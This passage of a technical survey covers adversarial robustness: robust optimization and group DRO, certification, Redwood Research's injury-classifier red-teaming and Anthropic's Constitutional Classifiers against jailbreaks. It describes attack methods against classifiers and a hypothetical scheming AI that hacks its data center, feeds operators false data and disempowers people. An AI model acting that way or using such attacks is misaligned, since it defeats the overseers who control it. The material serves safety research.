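Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested three color attacks and three diffusion attacks on a network that had been through bounded adversarial training. The network was the most robust of its architecture on a public ranking for small perturbations. The attacks changed its answer in 6,924 of 17,796 attempts, or 39%, even though the researchers had selected photographs that it classified correctly with high confidence.

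But in ratings by 346 participants, none of the six attacks produced images that passed as unmodified. Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example more strictly than the contest does, requiring that it pass as unmodified. This requirement matters a great deal for an attacker who has to get past a human guard, but much less when a policy has to satisfy an automated judge and nobody reads most of its answers.

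Some failures happen without an attacker. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog, fooled it with a granola bar and a traffic cone. The contest's standard network got about one in 80 of its most confident answers wrong even on ordinary pictures. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that some natural images are hard for many different models. It also concluded in 2023 that no defense against unrestricted attacks worked outside toy settings. Later evidence gives little reason to revise that conclusion. In a 2026 conference paper, Rando and colleagues suggest that language models may have become harder to attack on average but have barely improved in the worst case.

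### Deciding what counts as a failure

Without a bound on the changes, an altered input can't be assumed to have the original's label, so a person has to check it. For this reason, the contest planned to accept at most ten attacks a day from each team. Adversarial training would need far more labels. With three judges per picture, 100,000 attacks would require 300,000 judgments.

Using another model as the judge is much cheaper. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that one of their human studies costs about £215, while OpenAI's GPT-4o can rate almost 3,000 images for about $4.90. But GPT-4o consistently noticed the changes for only four of the six attacks, while people noticed them for all six. Both rated whether a picture looked modified, not whether it still showed the same object.

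Rando and colleagues see deeper problems with using models to judge whether text is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool them. If a defense contains a filter that resembles the judge, it can score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses. Human judges aren't always reliable either, because someone without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

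Borderline cases are another difficulty, because a deployed system has to respond to them. The contest discarded any picture that made a judge hesitate, such as a bird riding a bicycle. For language models, it isn't clear what should count as an attack. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no interesting weakness. Redwood Research faced similar ambiguity in deciding which story continuations described an injury.

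Mathematical guarantees are also harder to give, because the usual certificates cover only inputs within a stated distance of a given input. Rando and colleagues therefore want researchers who aim at scientific understanding to return to narrow, well-defined problems. They argue that if the field can't solve those, it has little hope of solving vague ones. Gilmer and colleagues preferred to start from realistic attackers, but they also proposed a compromise that keeps labels easy to obtain. Researchers would list families of changes that preserve content, such as rotations or new backgrounds, train on some of them and test on the others. This would at least show whether robustness carries over to unfamiliar changes, although an adversary could still use changes outside the list.

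### Why alignment needs the wider threat model

A policy trained against a reward model can produce any text. The answers that the reward model overrated, such as the one about a tornado, were not slight variations on good ones. A KL penalty doesn't rule out very strange answers if they are rare enough.

A scheming model could take an ordinary news report or a working password as a sign that nobody is watching. No small change to a training example would produce such a sign, and testers may be unable to fake one convincingly during training. Changes in the world can cause failures in the same way without any hostile intent, since new laws, products or events don't stay within a fixed distance of old data.

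Christiano's 2016 model of catastrophes already let the adversary choose any plausible observations. The contest's rule that pictures must be unambiguous serves the same purpose as his plausibility condition.

Developers can define a catastrophic output without labeling the input, but a test based on that definition can miss harm spread across several outputs. As Rando and colleagues point out, replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack on a classifier, because the correct label changes too. Instructions for building explosives, by contrast, are a failure whatever the prompt was, so a catastrophe predicate needs to check only the output. But a user can split a harmful request into several innocent questions and assemble the answers. A predicate that checks each answer separately would not flag any of them.

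## Robust optimization as a mathematical statement of the goal

A catastrophe predicate defines failure for a single output. To train a model or choose between models, developers also need an objective that compares whole models by their worst behavior. Statisticians began studying such objectives in the 1940s.

### Wald's maximin rule

Abraham Wald studied choices whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Someone who knows how probable each state is can choose the option with the best average result. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered it generally reasonable to minimize the greatest possible risk when these probabilities don't exist or are unknown. Stated in terms of payoffs, this is the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Sniedovich illustrates the rule with three options and five scenarios in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*.

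| Option | Payoff in each scenario | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 4, 6, 9 | 5.6 | 4 |
| B | 8, 9, 7, 1, 2 | 5.4 | 1 |
| C | 8, 8, 3, 7, 5 | 6.2 | 3 |

If the scenarios are equally likely, C is best on average, but the maximin rule picks A.

Wald showed that, under fairly weak conditions, the decision that minimizes the maximum risk also minimizes the average risk under one particular distribution, which he called the least favorable. A worst-case problem is therefore much like an average-case problem in which an opponent sets the probabilities.

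In machine learning, the decision is the choice of parameters θ. The robust optimization problem, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace to a 1973 proposal by Soyster, is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{z\in U} L(\theta,z),$$

where *z* is an input with its correct output and *U* is the uncertainty set, the set over which the objective takes its maximum. Mądry and colleagues used a variant for adversarial training:

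$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Only the inner part of this formula is a worst case. The outer part is an average over ordinary examples, so rare inputs still get almost no weight.

Christiano's goal of no catastrophes at all is closer to a problem with a constraint:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[r(x,f_\theta(x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,f_\theta(x))=0\ \text{ for every } x\in U.$$

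Here *r* scores the quality of an output, and the catastrophe predicate *c* equals 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from Redwood Research, separates quality from catastrophe in the same way. They point out that giving catastrophes a very negative score could merge the two, but separating them lets adversarial training focus on a simpler target.

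Sniedovich calls a decision admissible if it satisfies the constraints in every state. If no decision is admissible, the problem has no solution. That could easily happen with neural networks, and the formula would then rank a network with one catastrophic input no higher than a network with a million of them. Sniedovich describes one alternative that scores each decision by the share of states in which it meets the constraints, which brings the goal back to something like a failure rate.

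### Distributions near the training data

Robust optimization gives every point in the uncertainty set equal standing, however unlikely it is. According to Kuhn and colleagues, researchers worried that this made it too conservative in practice and turned to distributionally robust optimization (DRO), in which the uncertainty set contains whole distributions:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in U}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[L(\theta,z)].$$

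If *U* contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary training. If *U* contains every distribution over some set of inputs, this is the robust problem again, because the opponent can put all the probability on the worst input. Most uses of DRO fall between these extremes.

A common choice for *U* is a divergence ball, which contains every distribution *Q* whose divergence from the training distribution *P* is at most some radius ρ. Even a small KL ball can include distributions that give rare failures a lot of weight. For example, a radius of half a nat lets the opponent raise the probability of a one-in-a-million input to about 5%. But KL balls and some similar sets exclude every distribution that puts weight on something impossible under *P*, whatever the radius, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains. In practice *P* is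 usually the training data itself, so the opponent can only reweight examples that developers already have.

A Wasserstein ball also allows new inputs. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. With a radius of 0.1, the opponent could move every input by 0.1, or move 1% of the inputs by 10 and leave the rest alone. A norm-bounded attacker with the same limit could move no input by more than 0.1. In the 2016 paper's numerical test, Wasserstein balls tended to produce more realistic worst cases.

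Kuhn and colleagues note that the ball's radius can shrink as data accumulates, until DRO turns into ordinary optimization. Shrinking it makes sense if the ball allows for sampling error, but less sense if the ball represents an adversary or a changing world, since neither becomes less dangerous as the training set grows.

Conditional value at risk takes a more direct approach and averages the loss over the worst fraction α of cases. *Consistency of Distributionally Robust Risk- and Chance-Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2020) gives a formula equivalent to

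$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_t\Big\{t+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best *t* is the loss at which the worst fraction α begins, and the second term adds the average excess above it. This is also a form of DRO, in which the opponent may multiply the probability of any input by at most 1/α.

Suppose again that a model has a loss of 0.1 on ordinary inputs and 10 on one input in a million. At α = 1%, its conditional value at risk is about 0.101, so the rare failure barely changes the measure. The measure reaches 10 only when α is one in a million. To use conditional value at risk against very rare catastrophes, developers would have to set α about as low as the failure rate, and they would then need millions of examples to estimate the measure.

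### When the two objectives disagree

Suppose 95% of users write in a common language and 5% in a rare one, and a developer has two models to choose from.

| Model | Error, common language | Error, rare language | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 40% | 2.95% | 40% |
| Second | 4% | 10% | 4.3% | 10% |

The first model has the lower average error, but the second does better on its worst group. If a fraction *q* of users write in the rare language, the average errors are 1 + 39*q* and 4 + 6*q* percent. These are equal at *q* = 1/11, so the second model is better on average once more than about 9% of users write in the rare language. A developer who expects the share to stay near 5% has little reason to choose the second model unless errors in the rare language are especially harmful.

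The result also depends on what the opponent may reweight. Suppose the opponent can multiply the probability of any single input by up to 20, which makes the objective conditional value at risk with α = 5%. The opponent puts all the extra weight on inputs the model gets wrong, in either language. The first model's error rises to 20 × 2.95% = 59% and the second's to 86%, so the first model does better on this objective, as it does on average. To protect speakers of the rare language, the developer has to define the uncertainty set in terms of groups.

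### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this idea to neural networks. Their uncertainty set contains every mixture of *m* groups chosen in advance. The worst mixture always puts all its weight on one group, so the objective reduces to

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[L(\theta,x,y)].$$

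They chose groups in which a shortcut would fail. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can classify most pictures correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize hair color in celebrity photographs, and the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue that it does.

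The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group.

1. It draws an example and computes the model's loss on it.
2. It raises the weight of the example's group, by more if the loss is high, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It updates the model on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Group DRO takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. With standard settings, ordinary training reached 94.8% average accuracy on CelebA but only 41.1% on the worst group, and group DRO did no better on the worst group. On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

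The networks were large enough to fit every training example almost perfectly, so the loss was near zero in every group and the worst-case objective had almost nothing left to improve. The failures on the small groups appeared only on new pictures. A network can memorize 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land and still rely on the background to classify new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, they made the usual penalty on large parameters 10,000 times stronger. The network could no longer fit every example, so the objective determined which ones it got wrong. With ordinary training, the errors were concentrated in the small groups, and worst-group accuracy on new pictures fell to 21.3%. Group DRO prevented this and reached 84.6%. The stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI,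 but stopping training early did.

The researchers also compared group DRO with a simpler method that samples every group equally often. They tuned all the methods for this comparison, and group DRO could include an extra adjustment for small groups, where results on new data tend to be worse.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, average / worst group | Equal sampling, average / worst group | Group DRO, average / worst group |
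|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Equal sampling did nearly as well on the image tasks but slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, because some groups are harder to learn than others. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always gives the same solution as DRO, but Sagawa and colleagues constructed a non-convex example in which no fixed weights do.

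The initial failure matters for high-stakes reliability too. Once a developer has trained a model to avoid every known catastrophe, its worst-case loss on the training data is almost zero. A model that had merely memorized the right answers to those cases would have the same low loss, so the developer can't tell from the training loss which kind of model they have.

### Attacks and certificates

Group DRO can compute its maximum exactly because it has only a few groups to compare. A ball around a picture contains far too many inputs to check, so developers have to estimate the maximum from one side or the other:

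$$L(\theta,z_{\text{attack}})\;\le\;\max_{z\in U}L(\theta,z)\;\le\;B(\theta).$$

An attack produces one bad input *z*, and the loss on *z* is a lower bound on the true maximum. A certificate proves an upper bound *B* on the loss for every input in *U*. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial training reduces only the lower bound. If a stronger attack exists, the true maximum may still be high.

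One way to get an upper bound is to limit how strongly a network reacts to changes. A network is *K*-Lipschitz if its scores never change by more than *K* times the change in the input. If the highest score for a picture is *F*₁ and the second highest is *F*₂, then no change smaller than

$$\frac{F_1-F_2}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

can alter the answer, with changes measured as the square root of the sum of squares. For instance, if *K* is 1 and the top two scores are 3.0 and 2.4, the certified radius is 0.42. This takes no more work than running the network once.

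It is hard to find a small enough *K*. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid bound, but it is often much too large. If each of ten layers could double a change, the bound would be 1,024 and the radius in the example would shrink to about 0.0004. Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1 and train them to keep the top two scores far apart.

*LipNeXt* (2026) compares several such networks. On CIFAR10, one from 2022 classified 71.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and had certified correct answers for 49.0% at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture, moves each color value by about two of its 255 steps. LipNeXt did better than earlier networks on nearly every measure, but not on certified accuracy at this radius on CIFAR10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, a 2025 network had 41.2%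 ordinary accuracy and only 12.1% certified accuracy at the same radius. In these comparisons, proofs cover at best about half the pictures, even for tiny changes to small pictures.

Such a certificate also proves only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently calls a panda a gibbon, a certificate may guarantee that it will make the same mistake on every similar picture. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, but that requires labels, which nobody has for new inputs during deployment.

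Formal verification analyzes a finished network and can handle more general properties. In principle, a complete verifier always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. For networks built from the common ReLU units, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case efficiently. Many verifiers therefore use faster approximations, which can reject a safe network.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe verification as an open problem. A typical task in the competition is to decide whether a network gives the same label to every image within a given distance of one picture. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Counterexamples are easy to check by running the network, but the result for an input very close to the boundary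 can depend on the software, because real networks round their numbers while many proofs assume exact arithmetic. The organizers had to specify a particular software version to make their rulings reproducible.

Faster verifiers would still need a specification, and Christiano tried to supply one with a trained model of the overseer. Ziegler and colleagues couldn't use certificates because they had deliberately chosen a kind of failure that nobody can specify formally.

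### Robust preference training

Researchers have recently applied these methods to the training of language models. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss for a pair of answers to a prompt *x*, where people preferred *y_w* to *y_l*, is

$$\ell(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right]\right),$$

which falls as the policy shifts toward the preferred answer, relative to the starting policy π₀. The scale β sets how strongly a given shift counts. The robust version described in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) minimizes the average loss under the worst distribution of preference pairs within a given distance of the data. The aim is to protect the policy if preferences differ between countries, languages or groups of people, or change over time.

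Wrong labels are a problem for this approach. Suppose the argument of σ is 3, so the policy clearly favors one answer. If the label matches that answer, the loss is about 0.05. If an annotator clicked the wrong answer, the loss is about 3.05, more than 60 times as high. An opponent seeking high losses will therefore give extra weight to mislabeled examples, and the policy may learn from them.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) treats uncertainty about the labels directly. People or a reward model rank a whole list of answers, and the opponent may partly replace that ranking with a worse one. A list of eight answers has 40,320 possible rankings, but there is no need to search them because the worst one runs from the answer the policy scores lowest to the one it scores highest. In experiments, the method largely preserved performance when labels were clean and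 made training more robust when they were noisy. It also improved results when a reward model ranked new answers during training, as judged by the reward model's scores and by GPT-4, although GPT-4 is itself a learned judge.

Other work moves beyond fixed sets of preferences. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) addresses online alignment, where training continues on new answers. *TPO* (2026) adapts DPO to data from outside the training distribution.

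Robust optimization does not by itself prevent overoptimization of a reward model. The uncertainty set is usually centered on recorded preferences, but a policy that exploits a reward model may write answers unlike any that people compared. Every distribution in a KL ball around the data gives those answers zero probability, whatever the radius. A Wasserstein ball can include some of them, but *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* warns that the ball's distance measure may not match what people consider similar, and that labels can be systematically wrong.

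### Choosing the uncertainty set

These guarantees cover only the chosen set. Sniedovich distinguishes local robustness, which concerns a neighborhood of one expected state, from global robustness, which concerns every possible state. A local analysis leaves out everything outside the neighborhood, so anyone relying on it has to justify the neighborhood's location and size. For example, Mądry and colleagues' digit network withstood attacks within its limit but not the larger background changes that Gilmer and colleagues tried. Group DRO has the same weakness, because its groups encode shortcuts the researchers already knew about. Sagawa and colleagues left shifts beyond such groups for future work, although their additional experiments suggest that the groups need not be specified perfectly.

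A larger uncertainty set omits fewer possibilities but may lead to too much caution. Sagawa and colleagues avoided general divergence balls partly because using large ones can optimize a model for implausible distributions. Sniedovich gives the example of protecting a public facility from natural disasters. One project costs $12 million and prevents all damage. Another costs $6 million and prevents all damage except in the worst of five scenarios, where $7 million of damage remains. Under the worst-case rule, the first project is better because it costs $12 million, while the second could cost $13 million including damage. On average, the first project is cheaper only if the worst scenario has a probability above about 86%.

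Sniedovich answers the charge of excessive caution by saying that the extra cost can be seen as an insurance premium. The strength of this answer depends on the size of the possible loss. If the remaining damage were $7 billion instead of $7 million, the expensive project would cost less on average whenever the probability of the worst scenario exceeded about one in 1,200. For catastrophes on that scale, someone minimizing the average cost would often make the same choice as someone following the worst-case rule.

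Hodges and Lehmann proposed a compromise in 1952. A decision-maker first rules out every option whose maximum risk exceeds the lowest achievable maximum by more than a set amount, then picks the remaining option with the best average under a guessed distribution. If the set amount is $1 million, the cheaper project in the original example qualifies and is chosen unless the worst scenario is very likely, but in the $7 billion version it is ruled out. Developers can also limit how much average performance they lose to caution by applying the worst-case requirement only to catastrophes, as in the constrained problem above, and using the average for everything else.

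## Classifiers built for near-zero failure rates

In 2022, Redwood Research tried to build a system that would continue stories well without ever writing a sentence in which someone gets hurt. The project treated injury as a catastrophe to be avoided even in the worst case, and judged everything else the system did by its average quality. Christiano had proposed the project, and Redwood announced it as practice for engineers who will have to keep far more powerful systems from causing disasters.

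In his low-stakes work, Christiano had set catastrophes aside to concentrate on the training objective. Redwood did the reverse, choosing a task where anyone could judge the result so that only rare failures remained a problem. Ziegler and colleagues were thinking of developers who can pay people to check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions in deployment.

### The injury task

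The system receives three sentences from a story and writes one more. The catastrophe predicate is true if the new sentence introduces an injury to a person or animal, or reveals that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed. The injury must be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also count.

The system uses two models. A generator with 2.7 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on fan fiction, proposes sentences. A classifier with 304 million parameters scores each proposal for how likely it is to contain an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the proposal and the generator produces another, a procedure called rejection sampling. After 100 rejected proposals, the system outputs nothing. A catastrophe happens when the classifier accepts a sentence that contains an injury.

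The researchers trained the baseline classifier on 166,210 snippets, each a prompt and a completion. Injuries are rare in random fan fiction, so they looked for passages likely to contain them, such as those with "sliced" near a weapon and no mention of food. About 10% of the snippets were injurious. If a labeler was unsure about a snippet, the researchers treated it as injurious to make the classifier cautious.

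### Three attacks

Redwood then ran three rounds of adversarial training, each with a different attack.

1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand and checked the classifier's score in a web interface. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased the contractors' snippets with new names and details, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514 examples. Labelers found injuries in only 21% of them, compared with 46% of the handwritten ones.
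3. Contractors edited existing injurious snippets with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score, and when a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements in order of how much each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

For every adversarial example they added, the researchers removed an ordinary one, so that all four classifiers trained on the same amount of data.

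The attackers could write any completion they liked, including sentences the generator would almost never produce, which made failures easier to find. Redwood also allowed this because a future scheming model might behave very differently in a situation that developers can't predict or reproduce, so the classifier should cope with many kinds of strange text.

The researchers also tried to train a language model as the attacker, rewarding it for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. It often found harmless snippets that one classifier wrongly rejected, and its snippets were too alike. Redwood argued in its announcement that this approach shouldn't work, because if the attacker and the classifier start from the same model, the classifier should be able to recognize any injury that the attacker can. But Bukharin and colleagues later broke leading reward models with an adversary that relied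 on a similar kind of disagreement.

### A very strict threshold

A strict threshold blocks some harmless sentences, which could make the stories worse. To measure this effect, Ziegler and colleagues showed people pairs of completions, one from the filtered system and one from the unfiltered generator, and asked them to choose the better one. The filtered system's quality is the share of comparisons it wins, with ties counting as half a win, so 50% means that filtering doesn't make the completions worse.

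They reused the same ratings for every threshold. They collected between 4 and 100 pairs of unfiltered completions per prompt, and for any given threshold they counted wins only for completions the classifier would have accepted. They then chose the lowest threshold for which they could be 95% confident that quality was above 48%. The chosen thresholds were around 0.2%, so the system rejected a completion unless the classifier was almost certain it was safe. In a direct test on 5,000 new prompts, quality was between 49.2% and 49.6% for all four classifiers.

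Ziegler and colleagues report that the classifiers rejected about 25% of random snippets but 50–60% of proposals during rejection sampling. The second figure is higher because the generator has to try repeatedly on violent prompts. For example, a classifier might accept 90% of completions for four-fifths of prompts, but only 15% for the remaining fifth, which are set in the middle of fights. It would then reject 25% of completions with one completion per prompt, but 55% of all proposals if the generator kept trying on each prompt until one passed.

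The threshold could be this strict because most stories can continue without an injury, and a rejected sentence can be replaced by generating another. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability they achieved to this and say that it may not carry over to other tasks.

### Estimating the failure rate

To measure reliability on ordinary stories, the researchers collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for injuries. Of these, 2,447 (2.4%) were injurious, and the baseline classifier missed two of them.

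Dividing the missed cases by the number of accepted completions would give a biased failure rate. In the example above, fight prompts supply only 4% of the accepted completions in a test with one completion per prompt, but 20% of the finished system's output, because the generator keeps trying until a completion passes. If all the classifier's mistakes were on fight prompts, this calculation would understate the failure rate by a factor of five.

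Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to prompts with low acceptance rates. For each accepted snippet, they generated 100 more completions of its prompt *x* and measured the share *p*(*x*) that the classifier accepted. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat F=\frac{\sum w(x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum w(x)},\qquad w(x)=\frac{1}{p(x)},$$

where both sums run over the accepted snippets, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if people labeled the completion *y* injurious and 0 otherwise. In the example, a snippet from a fight gets a weight of 6.7 and any other snippet a weight of 1.1, which brings the fight prompts back to 20% of the total.

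| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Estimated failure rate (95% interval) | Harmless snippets rejected | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With manual attacks | 3 | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| With tool-assisted attacks added | 2 | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) | 24.5% | 49.4% |

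The baseline classifier alone reduced the share of injurious completions from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, a factor of 800. Further adversarial training did not measurably improve or worsen results on ordinary stories. The baseline already included some adversarial training, since all four classifiers used a method that slightly perturbs the training inputs.

The intervals are wide because each estimate depends on two or three missed cases. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly drawing new samples from their test set. About one sample in seven contains neither of the baseline's two misses and gives a failure rate of zero, so the baseline's interval starts at zero.

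The upper ends are probably too low. Weights in the test ranged from 1 to 100, and the baseline's estimate implies that its two misses had a combined weight of about 3. One more miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate more than 30-fold, to about 0.1%. Resampling the test set can't reveal kinds of failure it doesn't contain, and Ziegler and colleagues thought they had probably missed a few cases with high weights.

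### Twice as long to break

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. With the tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, they took 20 and 44 minutes.

The final classifier also withstood most of the attacks contractors had aimed at earlier versions. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on those earlier versions, so most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that training had not removed.

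The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten examples against each classifier without knowing which one they came from. The worst example against the baseline revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst against the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died earlier. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and many of the examples were ambiguous. Two labelers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary snippets. Labelers of the test data also couldn't answer "unsure", because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labels, so many borderline cases were labeled as injuries.

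The announcement reported that the tool-assisted attack was about 1,000 times cheaper than random sampling. At a failure rate of 0.003%, finding one failure by chance would require labeling about 30,000 snippets, which would cost about $10,000. A contractor using the tool could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8. A reader objected that contractors without the tool would also do far better than chance, and later measurements support this. At the same wage, finding a failure without the tool would cost about $12, so nearly all of the saving came from having people look for failures deliberately.

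Redwood added this comparison in an update to the preprint, and the published NeurIPS paper also includes it. A bug let 15 snippets based on validation data into the training set. According to one version of the appendix, the bug affected the choice of training settings, but according to another, fixing it left the choice unchanged. According to both, the bug did not affect the test set.

Another reader asked whether the project had worked at all, since it had only doubled the effort needed to break the classifier. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could not find a failure. Ziegler replied that he had also hoped for more. He thought 4,900 tool-assisted examples were too few for a model of that size, and guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear failure in the final classifier.

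### Redwood's second thoughts

Later in 2022, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research withdrew the optimistic tone of the announcement and expressed regret for giving a misleading impression. The researchers had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. They fell well short, because random sampling still turned up failures and adversarial training had not reduced their rate.

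Adversarial training had not removed the worst failures either. After the paper came out, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes using the attack tool to write a completion in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by unrelated words about patrol boats and spying. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below the 0.18% threshold.

A second follow-up found that the classifier had not learned its adversarial training data. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples as harmless, although labelers had marked 79% of the corresponding training examples as positive. (The published paper gives 62% as injurious, so the higher figure probably includes the "unsure" labels.) The classifier had learned to score such examples as slightly more likely to be injurious, but not to recognize the injuries, so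 any protection it gave against them came from the very strict threshold.

One of three changes Redwood Research proposed for future projects was to train on the most egregious failures. The contractors had been told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. A classifier trained only on hints of injury may not learn much about graphic injuries such as exploding eyes.

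Another was to update the classifier much more often. Redwood had retrained it only once while contractors were using the final attack tool, and many contractors found a simple trick they could repeat. Frequent retraining would have forced them to find new tricks. The researchers also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the adversarial examples, without becoming more robust to anything else, and frequent retraining might have prevented this. Similarly, KataGo's defenders later found that their program learned to beat each adversary but kept losing to new ones.

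Redwood did not consider the project a clear negative result either, since better execution might have changed the outcome. It took the results as evidence that developers shouldn't expect to achieve robustness on a hard task if they make many mistakes.

### Catastrophes that require competence

The third change was to the task itself. The injury classifier could fail just because it did not understand a story. For example, a small model might miss the loss of a limb if the sentence described it indirectly. Such failures are benign in Christiano's sense because they reflect limited ability. A larger classifier would have fewer of them, but that would teach researchers little about alignment.

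Redwood proposed studying competent catastrophes, which only a capable system can cause. For example, an AI system might hack into the data center where it runs, feed its operators false data so that everything seems normal, and then take further steps to disempower people. This requires very specific skills, and a system that has them can avoid the catastrophe simply by not using them. Redwood called this one of its core reasons for optimism about alignment.

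To fit this idea, the injury task would have to count only vividly described injuries and have the generator itself as its final product, with no separate filter. A generator that knew nothing about injuries would then almost never fail, because it would describe one only by chance. A generator that did fail would have to understand something about how writers describe injuries, so it should be able to learn to avoid describing them. Redwood had not tested this and was unsure whether it would work so neatly.

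A system that knows how to do something dangerous may not know every situation in which doing it would be a catastrophe. For instance, reading patients' records is routine for a hospital's AI system but a serious breach for an intruder's. The idea is also less reassuring about monitors and reward models than about the systems they judge. A monitor that doesn't understand what a more capable system is doing can fail the same way the injury classifier did, even when the catastrophe it misses takes great skill to cause.

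### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later applied a similar approach to a danger that people actually worry about. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters meant to stop a language model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filters have to withstand jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

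The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a domain. They reasoned that someone without expertise needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell whether an answer is correct. A jailbreak that sometimes produces a useful fact is much less useful to that person than one that reliably turns off the safeguards.

The method takes its name from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules listing what is allowed and forbidden. For example, the constitution allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

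1. A language model without training to refuse harmful requests writes questions and answers for each category in the constitution.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts or combine them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers see the same content in many forms. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. The researchers train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, together with a large collection of harmless text to keep false alarms down.

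Redwood had depended on contractors for its few thousand adversarial examples. Anthropic could generate as many as it wanted, and its researchers found that robustness generally improved with larger classifiers and more data. This supports Ziegler's suspicion that his small model and dataset had limited what adversarial training could achieve.

Chat users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. It has to predict from each partial answer *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ whether the complete answer, of length *T*, will be harmful. Its training loss is

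$$\lambda L_{\text{next}}+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\ell\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_1,\dots,t_k)\big),$$

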